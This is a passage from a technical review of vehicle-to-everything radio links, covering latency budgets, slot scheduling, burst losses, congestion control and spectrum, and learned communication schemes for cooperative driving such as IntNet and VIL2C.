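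Suppose a roadside unit (RSU) at the junction uses lidar to detect the car hidden behind the lorry and reports it to the other car by radio.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 0–100 ms | A lidar turning ten times a second passes over the car once per turn; a camera at 30 frames a second waits at most 33 ms |
| Detection and fusion | Tens of ms | Depends on the software and computer |
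| Encoding | Under 1 ms to 50 ms | ETSI's standard for routine status messages allows up to 50 ms to collect the data and build the message |
| Signing | About 1 ms or less | Typical of V2X security chips |
| Waiting for a radio slot | Under 1 ms to 100 ms | 802.11p on an idle channel at the low end, LTE-V2X at ten messages a second at the high end |
| Transmission | 0.4–1 ms | 300 bytes at 802.11p's usual 6 Mbit/s, or one LTE time slot |
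| Signature check | About 0.5 ms, plus any queue | A chip that checks 2,000 signatures a second |
| Waiting for the next decision | 0–100 ms | A policy that decides every 0.1 seconds |

If detection takes 50 ms, encoding is quick and the link is LTE-V2X, the total delay averages about 200 ms. In the worst case, with 50 ms for encoding, it is about 400 ms, even when every message arrives. At 50 km/h the hidden car moves 2.8 metres in 200 ms and 5.6 metres in 400 ms. The receiver can correct for most of this movement if the message contains the time of the lidar scan. If it contains only the time of sending, the receiver cannot account for the 100 ms or so between the scan and sending.

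A car reporting its own position doesn't have to wait for lidar and skips most of the sensor fusion, because its satellite receiver and motion sensors update many times a second. Checking message signatures can become a bottleneck in traffic. A car in range of 200 others, each sending ten messages a second, receives 2,000 messages a second, which is the most the chip in the table can check.

### Listening before transmitting

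IEEE 802.11p is a version of Wi-Fi for vehicles. Systems built on it are called DSRC in the United States and ITS-G5 in Europe. Before sending, the radio listens, and it transmits if the channel stays idle for a fixed time, between 0.06 and 0.15 ms depending on the message's priority. Otherwise it waits for the channel to clear, counts down a random number of 0.013 ms steps, pausing whenever the channel is busy, and then transmits. The random count makes it unlikely that all the waiting cars transmit together.

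ITS-G5 radios don't wait for a scheduled slot, so their delay is short when radio traffic is light. *Latency Components in 5G for Edge Application Discovery and Proximity Services* (2026) cites average measured link delays of about 10 ms for ITS-G5 and 25 ms for C-V2X, the family of links based on mobile-phone standards. Channel access takes well under a millisecond on an idle channel, so most of the 10 ms probably comes from the devices and their software.

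IEEE 802.11bd, the successor, keeps the same access procedure and adds stronger error correction and optional repeat transmissions. *Dual-Agent Q-Learning for Cross-Layer IEEE 802.11bd Optimization in Dense VANETs* simulated it at 20 to 90 vehicles per kilometre. With fixed settings, average latency was 31.1 ms and 94.2% of messages arrived. Learned control of power and message rate cut latency to 17.2 ms but almost doubled message loss.

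### Reserving a recurring slot

LTE-V2X can work directly between vehicles without a base station, using a method called sensing-based semi-persistent scheduling. Fouda, Berry and Vukovic (2023), in *Study of BSM Inter-Packet Gap Tails in C-V2X Networks*, describe the steps:

1. The radio monitors the channel continuously and notes which slots other vehicles have reserved during the past second.
2. When a message is ready, the radio lists the slots in roughly the next 100 ms and removes those that others have reserved with a strong signal.
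3. If less than 20% of the slots remain, it raises the signal threshold by 3 dB and tries again. In heavy traffic it therefore accepts slots that more distant vehicles are already using.
4. It picks one at random from the fifth of the slots with the least measured energy.
5. It uses the same slot in every period for the next 5 to 15 messages. It then keeps the slot for another round with a probability of up to 80%.

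At a keep probability of 80%, a car keeps a slot for 50 messages on average, or five seconds at ten messages a second. The slot can fall almost anywhere in the 100 ms period, so the average wait is about half the period, as *A fixed-point model for semi-persistent scheduling of vehicular safety messages* (2018) also assumes. Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) simulated LTE-V2X at a city junction in *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication*. At every traffic density, mean latency was 50 to 53 ms and the 95th percentile was 96 to 98 ms. Their measurement leaves out signing and signature checking, so it cannot support their conclusion that these add negligible delay.

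A car whose slot falls 95 ms after its message is ready will send every message 95 ms late until it changes slot. In the platoon model with moderate gains, a 52 ms latency at ten messages a second requires a headway of about 0.54 seconds, and a 97 ms latency requires about 0.66 seconds. A platoon whose headway was set for the average latency would be string unstable whenever a member had a late slot.

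Sending more often shortens the wait. Fouda and colleagues list a maximum delay of 50 ms at 20 messages a second and 20 ms at 50. But the car then uses two to five times as much of the channel and has fewer slots to choose from. The application can instead shorten the wait by building its message just before the reserved slot, which uses no more of the channel. Some real links have lower latency than the simulation. Automotive Testing Technology International, a trade magazine, describes a test of two C-V2X modules in which latency started at about 13 ms at ten messages a second.

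### The 5G sidelink and the cellular network

The 5G version of the direct link, NR-V2X sidelink, has two modes. A base station can schedule transmissions when the vehicles are in coverage, and otherwise the vehicles choose their own resources (Todisco and Bazzi, 2026, *Can NR-V2X Sidelink support A2A links?*). In the scheduled mode, the base station knows every allocation in its cell and can prevent nearby vehicles from using the same slots. The autonomous mode, Mode 2, works much like LTE-V2X. *NS3Learn* (2026) describes vehicles that sense the channel, exclude reserved resources and keep the resources they choose for a random number of transmissions.

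NR-V2X has shorter time slots, commonly 0.5 or 0.25 ms, and lets a receiver report a failed message so that the sender can repeat it. This feedback works for messages to one vehicle or a defined group, but not for broadcasts. It therefore suits an agreement between two merging cars better than routine status messages. Repeating a message a few milliseconds later helps little if a lorry is still blocking the signal.

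Reservations also work badly for messages that a car can't foresee, such as a warning of hard braking, because other vehicles don't know the slot will be in use. European status messages are irregular too, since a car sends them more often when its position, speed or heading changes quickly. *NS3Learn* cites simulations in which LTE-V2X scheduling performed worse with irregular messages.

A car can also send its message through a base station and the operator's network. This route reaches cars around corners and far beyond direct radio range, but it adds an uplink, a core network or roadside server, and a downlink. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, compared the two routes in Modena by sending the same video packets directly over ITS-G5 and through a 5G network from a car driving at about 30 km/h. ITS-G5 delivered 96.7%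 of the packets first, but this figure holds only if the paper's printed formula is a misprint, because its sign is the opposite of the one explained in the text. The 5G route lost packets at a more even rate over the course, whereas ITS-G5 had low loss only near a roadside unit. A car that needs both speed and coverage therefore has a reason to use both routes.

### Why losses come in bursts

In 802.11p, a common cause of loss is the hidden transmitter. Suppose that cars A and C approach a junction on crossing roads, with a building between them, and car B is at the corner:

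1. A checks the channel, detects nothing and starts to send.
2. C cannot detect A's signal through the building, so it also finds the channel idle and starts to send.
3. The two signals overlap at B, which may decode neither, or only the stronger.
4. Broadcasts have no acknowledgement, so neither sender learns of the loss or repeats the message.

A 300-byte message takes about 0.44 ms to send, and any message from a hidden car that starts within 0.44 ms before or after the start of that message will overlap it. With 20 hidden cars each sending ten messages a second at random times, overlaps spoil about 16% of A's messages at B, unless A's signal is much stronger.

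LTE-V2X radios have the same problem, because A cannot read C's reservation. They also have a problem of their own, which occurs even when no building blocks the signal. The radios are half-duplex, so they cannot receive while they transmit. If two cars reserve the same millisecond, each misses every message from the other, even if they use different frequencies and everyone else receives both. If they also choose the same frequency, their signals collide at other receivers too. The two cars cannot directly detect this, since each is transmitting whenever the other is.

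If cars send a message every 100 ms, two of them have about a 1% chance of transmitting in the same millisecond at any time. If each keeps its slot for 50 messages on average, an overlap lasts about 25 messages, or 2.5 seconds, before one of them moves to another slot. Each pair of cars would therefore lose contact for about 2.5 seconds roughly every four minutes. If the same 1% of messages were lost independently, a pair would lose three in a row only about once every 28 hours. At 50 km/h a car travels 35 metres in 2.5 seconds, most of the 55 metres that the two cars behind the lorry had available to react in.

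SAE's remedy is the one-shot transmission, in which the radio sends one message in a different slot every few messages and then returns to its reserved slot. Fouda and colleagues simulated one-shots after every 5 to 15 messages and after every 2 to 6. For cars 200 metres apart on a 20 MHz channel, gaps of more than three seconds between received messages became about 95% rarer with the less frequent one-shots and 99.6% rarer with the more frequent ones. Reception fell by a relative 2.2% and 5.3%, respectively. At 800 vehicles per kilometre the benefit was smaller, because a one-shot was likely to cause another collision.

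This trade-off is worthwhile for emergency braking but does little for string stability. One-shot transmissions also leave the underlying slot conflict in place. In *Improving One-Shot Transmission in NR Sidelink Resource Allocation for V2X Communication* (Lee and Kim, 2023), vehicles abandoned a conflicting slot as soon as they identified the conflict, which shortened the worst gap by about 500 ms and cut total collisions by 15% to 57% compared with standard one-shot transmissions.

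Half-duplex loss is a particular problem for vehicles that coordinate, because their controllers may run in step. Zhan (2026), in *Characterizing the Impact of C-V2X PC5 Radio on Cooperative Driving Automation*, connected two real C-V2X radios to a simulation of three cars following one another by agreement. When the cars transmitted simultaneously, loss rose and they spent less time cooperating. Sending more often also raised the percentage lost, but increased the time spent cooperating. Both can happen if, for example, an agreement lapses after half a second without a message. With independent losses, five messages in that time at 10% loss all fail once in 100,000 times, whereas ten at 20% loss all fail about once in ten million.

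### Fewer messages in dense traffic

All vehicles in range share the same transmission slots. The SAE profile for LTE-V2X divides a 20 MHz channel into ten subchannels, and an ordinary status message occupies two of them for a millisecond. The channel can therefore carry at most 500 messages every 100 ms, and it carries fewer in practice because vehicles choose their slots without coordination.

To avoid overload, SAE makes vehicles send less often as traffic becomes denser. Each car counts the vehicles it has detected within 100 metres during the past second and smooths the count into an estimate $N$. In the version that Fouda and colleagues simulated, the interval between messages, in milliseconds, is

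$$I = \min\left(600,\ \max\left(100,\ 100\cdot\frac{N}{25}\right)\right)$$

The ages below add a latency of 50 ms.

| Vehicles per km of road | Vehicles within 100 m | Interval | Usual peak age | Peak age after one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 25 | 100 ms | 150 ms | 250 ms |
| 400 | 80 | 320 ms | 370 ms | 690 ms |
| 800 | 160 | 600 ms | 650 ms | 1,250 ms |

Slow traffic makes old data less harmful. In a jam moving at 5 m/s, a car covers about 3 metres in 650 ms. But the vehicle count that sets the message rate includes stationary vehicles, so a long queue at a junction reduces the message rate of the few cars crossing it. SAE's rules for DSRC reduce this problem by letting a car send early when it brakes hard or when its neighbours' estimate of its position is probably inaccurate.

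Qualcomm (2020), which makes C-V2X chips, did not report age of information for its track test with up to 250 background devices, and noted that congestion control could raise it to 600 ms. Omitting this measure is reasonable when judging a radio, but a driving policy has to act on the old data whatever the reason for its age.

### Range and reception on real roads

With a clear line of sight, direct links reach much further than most manoeuvres need. *A survey on road safety and traffic efficiency vehicular applications* (2024) describes a C-V2X roadside unit that covered 1,400 metres with line of sight and at least 400 metres without it in a test. Another unit, on a road bridge, had reception above 90% out to at least 550 metres. The Utah Department of Transportation (UDOT) found that reception range exceeded 300 metres in over 99% of its C-V2X tests and over 97% of its DSRC tests, with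 C-V2X reaching about 25% further on average.

On a test bed in Dresden, *VALISENS* (2025) measured a one-way delay of 3.0 ms on average and 5.0 ms at most, and a line-of-sight range of more than 1 km. The statistics cover about 2,700 messages over three hours, or one every four seconds, so the channel was almost empty.

Obstacles and equipment affect link performance more than the choice of radio technology does. *Measurement-Based Performance Evaluation of SmartRSUs with Heterogeneous Antenna Architectures for V2X Communications* (2026) compared three roadside units. The one with built-in antennas lost the most packets and covered the smallest area, while a commercial unit kept its connection even in partly obstructed places.

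Abrar and colleagues show most clearly how distance and density combine to affect reception, though only in simulation and only for messages received at an RSU. At 10 to 30 vehicles per kilometre, about 95% of messages arrived overall, and reception stayed above 90% out to about 450 metres. At 40 or more vehicles per kilometre, reception started at about 85% even at short range. When they modelled buildings blocking the signal, reception did not reach 90% at any distance or density. Two cars on crossing roads, each 55 metres from the junction, are at least 78 metres apart, so a direct message between them would be unreliable in this model, even though direct messages are most valuable in that situation.

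The field results without line of sight are better than those Abrar and colleagues simulated, probably because the field test used automatic repeats, which they switched off. Their simulator also lacks one-shot transmissions, so it exaggerates long gaps between messages. A roadside unit with a view of both roads is a good solution to the corner problem, although relaying a message through it means waiting for a second slot.

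Larger messages reduce delivery, as denser traffic does. Abrar and colleagues also tested Falcon-512, a signature designed to withstand quantum computers, which makes a message occupy four subchannels instead of two. At 20 vehicles per kilometre, delivery fell from 95.4% to 79.9%. Messages that contain planned trajectories are also longer than plain status messages and would load the channel in the same way.

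There is less field evidence on dense traffic. NHTSA (2024), the US road safety agency, reported that on closed courses LTE-V2X performed much like DSRC and sustained ten messages a second when a few cars had a clear view of each other. The two technologies also performed similarly in its initial results under heavy congestion. *Simulated versus Field Test LTE V2X Per Performance* (Yılmaz, 2025) compared a simulator with US Department of Transportation field tests from 2021 and 2022. The simulated error rates stayed within the field tests' 95% confidence intervals with messages every 600 ms and with congestion control on, but sometimes fell outside them at 100 ms. Simulation is therefore least certain at 100 ms, the message interval that cooperative driving most often assumes. The department's page on the programme, U.S. DOT's *LTE-V2X Analysis*, still lists its summary of observations as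 forthcoming.

### Spectrum

The United States once reserved 75 MHz for vehicles, from 5.850 to 5.925 GHz. According to U.S. DOT's *Test Plan and Test Procedures Summary* (2021), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) moved 45 MHz of this to Wi-Fi and left 30 MHz for transport. The FCC's later *Second Report and Order* adopts C-V2X for the remaining band. Messages routed through a mobile network use the operator's own frequencies. DSRC roadside units must stop operating by 14 December 2026. ITS America's *Future of V2X in 5.9 GHz Report* (2024) reports that the transport industry has called for more spectrum, particularly for advanced applications.

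In the European Union, road and urban rail safety share 60 MHz from 5.875 to 5.935 GHz, and road vehicles have priority in the lower 40 MHz. The rules do not prescribe one radio technology, so ITS-G5 and C-V2X have to coexist. China assigned 20 MHz, from 5.905 to 5.925 GHz, to direct LTE-V2X in 2018. A car maker selling in these markets therefore cannot rely on one radio and one channel plan.

### Which requirements the links meet

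Data rate alone keeps LTE-V2X from meeting many of the requirements in TS 22.186. Under the SAE profile, it can send at most 2,481 bytes in one millisecond on a 20 MHz channel, or 19.8 Mbit/s shared by every vehicle in range.

| Requirement in TS 22.186 | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Platoon reports, 500 ms | Met | Every link is fast enough |
| Platooning and lane change at the lowest automation levels, 25 ms and 90% | Met in light traffic | 802.11p averages about 10 ms; LTE-V2X needs 50 messages a second to keep its slot wait within 20 ms |
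| Information sharing, 6,500 bytes ten times a second | Met for a few vehicles | About 33 vehicles would fill an LTE-V2X channel |
| Sensor data, 1,600 bytes, 100 ms, 99% and 1,000 m | Missed by LTE-V2X in simulation | At best about 95% arrived, and 90% only out to 450 m |
| Collision avoidance, 2,000 bytes 100 times a second, 10 ms and 99.99% | Missed by LTE-V2X; unproven for other links | One vehicle would use a tenth of the channel |
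| Emergency trajectory alignment, 3 ms and 99.999% | Not shown by any link | Even the nearly empty Dresden channel averaged 3 ms |
| Sensor data or video at 25 Mbit/s or more | Missed by LTE-V2X | One vehicle would need more than the whole channel |

3GPP designed the 5G sidelink, a direct link, for the stricter rows, but the sidelink's autonomous mode has the same half-duplex limit as LTE-V2X. *Enhancing 5G V2X Mode 2 for Sporadic Traffic* (2025) proposes improvements to that mode and tests them against a 10 ms latency limit with a loss target of 10% or 0.1%. Even the 0.1% target is ten times the loss that the collision-avoidance row allows.

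Congestion control conflicts with the requirements in the same rows. ETSI's specification gives 3,100 to 4,300 cars per square kilometre as an example of a crowded American motorway interchange. At that density, a circle with a radius of 100 metres would contain about 97 to 135 cars. The SAE formula would then have each car send a message only every 390 to 540 ms, while the collision-avoidance row requires one every 10 ms.

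For remote driving over the cellular network, ETSI asks for 5 ms latency and 99.999% reliability. Cauchi and colleagues write that remote driving systems typically aim for an end-to-end latency of 100 to 150 ms. The two figures are not directly comparable because the second also includes the camera, video coding and display, but designers evidently build these systems without waiting for 5 ms networks.

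The strictest reliability figures are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a link loses no more than one message in 10,000 (99.99% reliability), a test needs about 30,000 messages without a loss, which takes 50 minutes at ten messages a second. For one in 100,000 (99.999%), it needs about 300,000 messages, which takes more than eight hours. These figures assume that losses are independent, and a link that loses messages in bursts needs a longer test.

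## Choosing what to send, to whom and when

Status messages alone can congest an LTE-V2X channel in dense traffic, so anything a car sends beyond its position and speed leaves less channel capacity for other cars. Designers of cooperative policies have to choose what each car sends, to which cars and when, and many now have the policies learn part of this during training.

### Four kinds of content

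The basic message is the vehicle state: position, speed, heading and size. A declared intention adds the path the car plans to follow. Perception features are the intermediate numbers that a detection network computes from camera or lidar data. A learned vector is a list of numbers that a policy network produces, and only training determines what they mean.

The table gives a data rate for each at ten messages a second. The sizes are worked examples, and the learned vector's size is based on the settings of IntNet, a system described below.

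| Content | Assumed message | Size | Rate at 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle state | An ordinary status message | 300 bytes | 24 kbit/s |
| Declared intention | The state plus 30 planned positions and speeds, 8 bytes each | 540 bytes | 43 kbit/s |
| Learned vector | 143 numbers of 4 bytes each | 572 bytes | 46 kbit/s |
| Perception features, one vector per object | 50 objects, 256 numbers of 2 bytes each | 25.6 kB | 2 Mbit/s |
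| Perception features, dense map | 200 × 200 grid cells, 64 numbers of 2 bytes each | 5.1 MB | 410 Mbit/s |

Cars from any manufacturer can read a state message, but the message describes only its sender. Perception features also cover HVs and pedestrians, which send nothing. They keep detail that a list of detected objects would drop, so two cars that each have a weak, partial view of the same cyclist can combine their features into a firm detection. But features are large, and one dense feature map would occupy a whole 20 MHz LTE-V2X channel for about two seconds.

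Hao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Research Challenges and Progress in the End-to-End V2X Cooperative Autonomous Driving Competition*, report on a contest for which more than 30 teams registered. The leading perception teams used sparse queries, with one vector per detected object, instead of dense maps. In the example above, this shrinks the message 200-fold, but nine cars sending 50 objects each would still fill the LTE-V2X channel. Few teams tried adapting what they sent to the available bandwidth.

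Learned vectors are much smaller, but they still take up channel capacity. At the coding rate of an ordinary status message, 572 bytes need four subchannels instead of two. When Abrar and colleagues simulated longer signatures, the same increase sharply reduced delivery. Cars would have to send the vector in addition to the status message, which other cars still need.

### Gates, attention, thresholds and schedules

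The simplest way to send less is a gate, a learned switch that opens or closes at each step:

$$g_i^t \sim \text{Bernoulli}\left(\sigma(w^\top h_i^t)\right)$$

Here $h_i^t$ is the policy network's summary of the information available to car $i$, $w$ is a set of learned weights and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The car sends a message if $g_i^t = 1$. Training treats the gate as another action, so it adjusts "send" and "stay silent" in the same way as Go and Stop. Liu and colleagues describe several variants, including IC3Net, which has a binary gate of this kind, and Gated-ACML, which drops a message if it would change the estimated reward by less than a threshold.

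A gate's weakness is that it relies on the sender's knowledge. A car's message is most useful when another car cannot see it, but a car hidden behind a lorry may have no way of detecting this.

Attention starts from the receiver instead. In TarMAC, each sender $i$ attaches a short signature $k_i$ to its message, and receiver $j$ compares it with a query $q_j$ that represents what it needs:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_j)}{\sum_l \exp(k_l^\top q_j)}$$

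The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ determines how much message $i$ contributes to the receiver's summary. A car about to merge can learn to give most weight to the vehicle beside its target gap. But the receiver computes these weights after the messages have arrived, so attention alone saves no airtime. Other methods use attention to cut links before messages are sent. On a broadcast radio, this saves airtime only if a car cuts all its links, since one transmission takes the same airtime whether one car needs it or ten do.

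Temporal message control saves airtime directly. A car sends only if its message has changed enough since the last one it sent, or if it has been silent too long:

$$\lVert m_i^t - m_i^{\text{last}} \rVert_2 > \delta \quad \text{or} \quad t - t_i^{\text{last}} > w_s$$

Between messages, the receiver reuses the last one and marks it invalid once the maximum silence $w_s$ has passed without an update. The formula that Liu and colleagues print compares the current message with the one from the previous step. A slow, steady change would therefore never trigger a transmission, and only the maximum silence would limit the error.

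European status messages already follow a hand-written rule of this type. A car sends one when its position has changed by more than 4 metres, its speed by more than 0.5 m/s or its heading by more than 4 degrees, and at least once a second. At a steady 50 km/h this gives about three messages a second instead of ten, but each remaining message matters more. Until a second has passed without a message, a receiver cannot tell whether the car had nothing new to report or its message was lost.

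A limit on the time between messages is useful in any scheme, because two schemes that save the same number of messages can leave gaps of very different lengths. *When Mean Age Is Not Enough* (2026) compares schedules for a leader that transmits to a follower in about 15% of time steps. Evenly spaced messages come every six or seven steps. If the leader sends at random with the same frequency, about 4% of the gaps are longer than 20 steps, or two seconds at ten steps a second.

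The fourth mechanism caps the number of senders. In SchedNet, each agent computes a weight $w_i^t$ for the importance of its own message, and only the $K$ agents with the largest weights transmit:

$$\mathcal{S}^t = \operatorname{top}_K\left(w_1^t, \ldots, w_n^t\right)$$

This needs something that can compare the weights, so it suits a junction with an RSU or a base station that assigns slots. *A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing* (2025) uses an index derived from control theory in place of a learned weight. The index favours vehicles whose state is uncertain or whose situation is risky. It also favours those that have used little of their transmission budget, which the scheme tracks with a virtual queue:

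$$Y_i^{t+1} = \max\left(0,\ Y_i^t + d_i^t - \rho\right)$$

Here $d_i^t$ is 1 if the car sends, and $\rho$ is the share of steps in which it may send on average. With $\rho = 0.2$, sending once adds 0.8 to the queue and each silent step removes 0.2, so four silent steps offset one message. Such an index could ease a problem with SAE's congestion control, in which a long line of stationary cars slows the messages of the few cars that are crossing.

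Scheduling by the age of each vehicle's data needs no training and is a strong baseline for learned schedulers. *Topology-Age-Aware Cooperative Awareness in Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* (2026) cites a proof that, when every channel is equally good, always scheduling the vehicle with the oldest data minimises the expected total age. The proof assumes that one transmitter reaches everyone directly. Where vehicles are often out of each other's range, the paper proposes letting them rebroadcast one another's updates and choosing the transmission that would reduce age the most. A learned scheduler is worth training only if it accounts for something that age leaves out, such as the risk of a collision.

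### IntNet: sharing what a car expects to do

Most learned communication shares what agents currently observe. Parada, Yu and Angeloudis (2026), in *IntNet*, add what each car expects to do next. Each decision takes two rounds of messages:

1. Each car encodes its sensor readings into a vector and sends it with its "policy fingerprint", the probabilities its policy gave to each action at the previous step.
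2. A scheduler selects the links to use, and a graph attention network, which weights messages in much the same way as TarMAC, merges what arrives.
3. An observation predictor forecasts what the car's own sensors will show one step ahead, and then two.
4. The car runs its policy on each forecast. The resulting action probabilities are its intention.
5. The cars exchange intentions, merge them in the same way and act.

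The predictor $f$ works recursively. If $x_0$ is what the car's sensors show now, $x_h$ is the forecast $h$ steps ahead and $p_h$ is the set of neighbours' fingerprints for that step, then

$$x_h = f(x_{h-1},\ p_{h-1})$$

For the first forecast, $p_0$ stands for the fingerprints from the previous step, which the car has just received.

The fingerprints matter because what a car will observe depends on what its neighbours do. Predicting two steps ahead requires the neighbours' fingerprints for the next step, which they have not yet sent, so a real system would have to estimate them or exchange messages again. The predictor trains alongside the policy by comparing each forecast with what the sensors then measured. Forecasting more than two steps ahead made performance worse.

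Parada and colleagues tested IntNet in a modified version of the simulator Highway-env. Each car has 64 simulated lidar rays with a range of 80 metres, can exchange messages within 60 metres, and chooses between accelerating, braking, holding its speed and changing lane to either side. The highway scenario has four CAVs and four HVs, and the merge has three CAVs and two HVs. The junction has four CAVs and, according to the text, no HVs, although the list of settings includes two.

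The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which every CAV reached its destination. Parada and colleagues trained each method three times and ran 100 test episodes.

| Method | What the cars share | Highway | Junction | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | Nothing | 62.6% | 65.3% | 10.3% |
| IC3Net | Encoded state, with a gate | 59.5% | 70.7% | 10.5% |
| CommNet | Encoded state, averaged | 64.1% | 41.0% | 26.3% |
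| MAGIC | Encoded state, with learned links | 77.6% | 75.4% | 66.1% |
| IntNet | Encoded state and intention | 97.1% | 89.7% | 93.2% |

IntNet's advantage over MAGIC was largest at the merge, where a car has to rely on another to make room. IntNet also performed better than IC3Net as the junction filled. With ten CAVs, 5.2% of IntNet's episodes included a collision, against 15.4% of IC3Net's. With four, IntNet's collision rate was 1.1%, so if the two experiments used the same junction, most of its failures there were cars that did not arrive in time rather than crashes.

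The comparison supports sharing intentions, but it doesn't show whether a learned vector works better than a readable planned path of the same size, because none of the rival methods broadcasts such a path.

The scheduler cut the density of the communication graph, the share of possible links in use, from 1.0 to 0.41 at the junction. The success rate was 88.2% with the scheduler and 86.3% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Parada and colleagues describe this as up to 60% less communication, which is right if each link needs its own transmission. The reduction is smaller with broadcasts, because a car has to transmit whenever at least one of its links is open. If each car's three links were open 41% of the time independently, it would still transmit in about 79% of steps.

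Parada and colleagues leave packet loss and delay to future work, and both could hurt this design more than most. If each message has a 95% chance of arriving, a car in a group of four receives all six messages of the two rounds only about 74% of the time. With one reserved LTE-V2X slot every 100 ms, each round could take 100 ms, so the cars would act on readings up to 200 ms old. The cars would also all send at about the same time, which raised packet loss when Zhan tested it with real radios.

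### Learning to use the radio

Training can also choose how a message travels. In this line of research the agents are radios, and their actions are the channel, the transmit power and the moment of sending. The reward usually combines measures of the link, for example

$$r_t = w_1\,\text{PDR}_t - w_2\,\bar{D}_t - w_3\,\bar{A}_t$$

where PDR is the packet delivery ratio, the share of messages that arrive, $\bar{D}$ is the mean delay and $\bar{A}$ the mean age of information. The choice of terms matters. A radio rewarded only for its delivery ratio can learn to send rarely, because fewer messages collide on an emptier channel. It might deliver 99% of one message a second, which is worse for driving than 90% of ten. Age penalises that silence.

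A reward that stresses delay can increase message loss. In *Dual-Agent Q-Learning for Cross-Layer IEEE 802.11bd Optimization in Dense VANETs*, one learner sets the power and another the message rate. Latency fell, but message loss almost doubled. That is a bad trade-off for emergency braking, because three losses in a row would become more than seven times as likely if losses were independent.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares eight algorithms on the same task. Each agent is a V2V link that reuses frequencies from cars' uplinks to a base station. It picks a subchannel and one of four power levels, the lowest of which is effectively silence. Each new status message replaces any undelivered one. The table gives scores for 16 agents, scaled so that 1 equals a reference solution. Each IDQN agent learns alone to estimate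 the value of every action. IPPO is MAPPO without the critic's pooled information.

| Training with 16 agents | IDQN | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy per traffic layout | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One policy for 60,000 layouts | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| The same, with local information only | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Learning a single policy for many layouts was the hardest part, and it lowered the eight algorithms' performance by 35 percentage points on average. Policies that had learned this performed no worse on new layouts from the same traffic generator. Dropping information about distant links, which a real car would not have, helped most algorithms at this scale. MAPPO's pooled training added at most three points over IPPO.

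Vehicle layouts from a different kind of traffic are a harder test for trained radios. In *Physical-Risk-Aware Decentralized Agents for Constrained Vehicle Communications*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained radios for the 5G sidelink at a simulated junction with eight vehicles. Every 10 ms, each vehicle picks one of 14 radio resources and one of three power levels. During training, failed deliveries count for more between vehicles that could soon collide. A trained radio passes if at least 90% of messages arrive, at most 65% of the resources are in use, uplink service stays above a minimum, and the failure rate on these urgent links never exceeds about 3%.

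No trained policy passed on its own. Delivery was only 75% because cars kept choosing the same resources. When Peng and colleagues removed the training penalty for such clashes, all five training runs ended with every car on a single resource and nothing delivered. A hand-written filter that moves cars to free resources raised delivery to 93%. It changed about 42% of the choices, roughly twice the share that SIGN-MAPPO's conflict check changed. The filter relies on neighbouring cars telling each other their choices, and Peng and colleagues assumed that these messages always arrive.

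They then tested the filtered policies, without retraining, in conditions unlike those of training.

| Condition | Messages delivered | Failures on urgent links, worst moment | Training runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92.9% | 2.1% | 5 of 5 |
| 20% of neighbours' status messages lost | 92.7% | 3.3% | 1 of 5 |
| 12 vehicles | 89.8% | 2.1% | 1 of 5 |
| Speeds of 20–33 m/s | 93.1% | 5.9% | 0 of 5 |
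| 12 vehicles, high speed, delay and 10% loss | 90.4% | 8.5% | 0 of 5 |

Average delivery barely changed at high speed, but failures on the most important links nearly tripled, so an operator who watched only the average would miss the problem. The pass counts are also unstable near the limits. A separate test with 12 vehicles passed four of five runs, while one with the original eight passed only three.

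Peng and colleagues also ran semi-persistent scheduling, the standard method, in the same simulator. With eight vehicles, it delivered 92.9% of messages, compared with 92.5% for the learned policy, and with 12 vehicles the two were almost equal. The learned policy's advantage was that it left more capacity for the uplink, not that it delivered more safety messages. With 14 or more vehicles, every method failed in every run. These results come from a simplified channel model that uses invented coefficients for interference between the sidelink and the uplink.

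A radio policy can also be trained on a measure of the control loop. De Sant Ana and colleagues, for example, trained a bandwidth policy on the age of loop. At a junction run by an RSU, the same measure would help decide which message should get radio resources. If the RSU's latest instruction is based on a report that is already 200 ms old, sending the instruction 10 ms faster gains little, and the bandwidth is better used for the car's next report.

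### VIL2C: faster delivery for valuable messages

Ranking messages by age treats all messages of the same age as equally useful. Lei, Zheng and Shen (2025), in *Learning Value of Information towards Joint Communication and Control in 6G V2X*, instead measure a message by how much expected reward the receiver loses without it. They estimate this by training one policy with the information and one without, then comparing the results. By their test, information can improve a decision, and so be worth sending, only if it affects the next state or the reward, or helps to predict something that does. For example, a car in a platoon can use the acceleration of the vehicle ahead but not its colour.

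Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *VIL2C*, turn the value of a message into a rule for the radio. They define it as importance divided by latency:

$$\text{VoI}_{ij} = \frac{\xi_{ij}}{\tau_{ij}}, \qquad \xi_{ij} = D_{\text{KL}}\left(P(a_j \mid o_j, m_i)\ \|\ P(a_j \mid o_j)\right)$$

The importance $\xi_{ij}$ measures how far agent $i$'s message shifts agent $j$'s action probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a warning about a hidden car lowers the probability of Go from 0.9 to 0.1, its importance is about 1.76. An update that lowers it only to 0.85 scores about 0.012. Importance depends only on the size of the shift, so a mistaken message that reverses a correct decision can score as highly as a warning that prevents a crash.

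Latency $\tau_{ij}$ is the message length divided by the data rate, which rises with the bandwidth and power that the sender allocates to that recipient. Each sender has a fixed budget of both and divides it to maximise the total value of its messages. Zhang and colleagues derive a solution in which each recipient's share is proportional to the importance of its message. For example, if two recipients are at the same distance and one message is three times as important as the other, the more important message arrives in two-thirds of the time it would take under an equal split, and the other takes twice as long.

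The objective favours the urgent message even more than a proportional split does. Suppose the urgent message is worth 3 with the whole budget and the less important one is worth 1. An equal split then gives a total of 2, the proportional split gives 2.5, and allocating everything to the urgent message gives 3. Maximising the total would mean never sending the less important message. To prevent this, a car would need to guarantee each recipient a minimum share of the budget.

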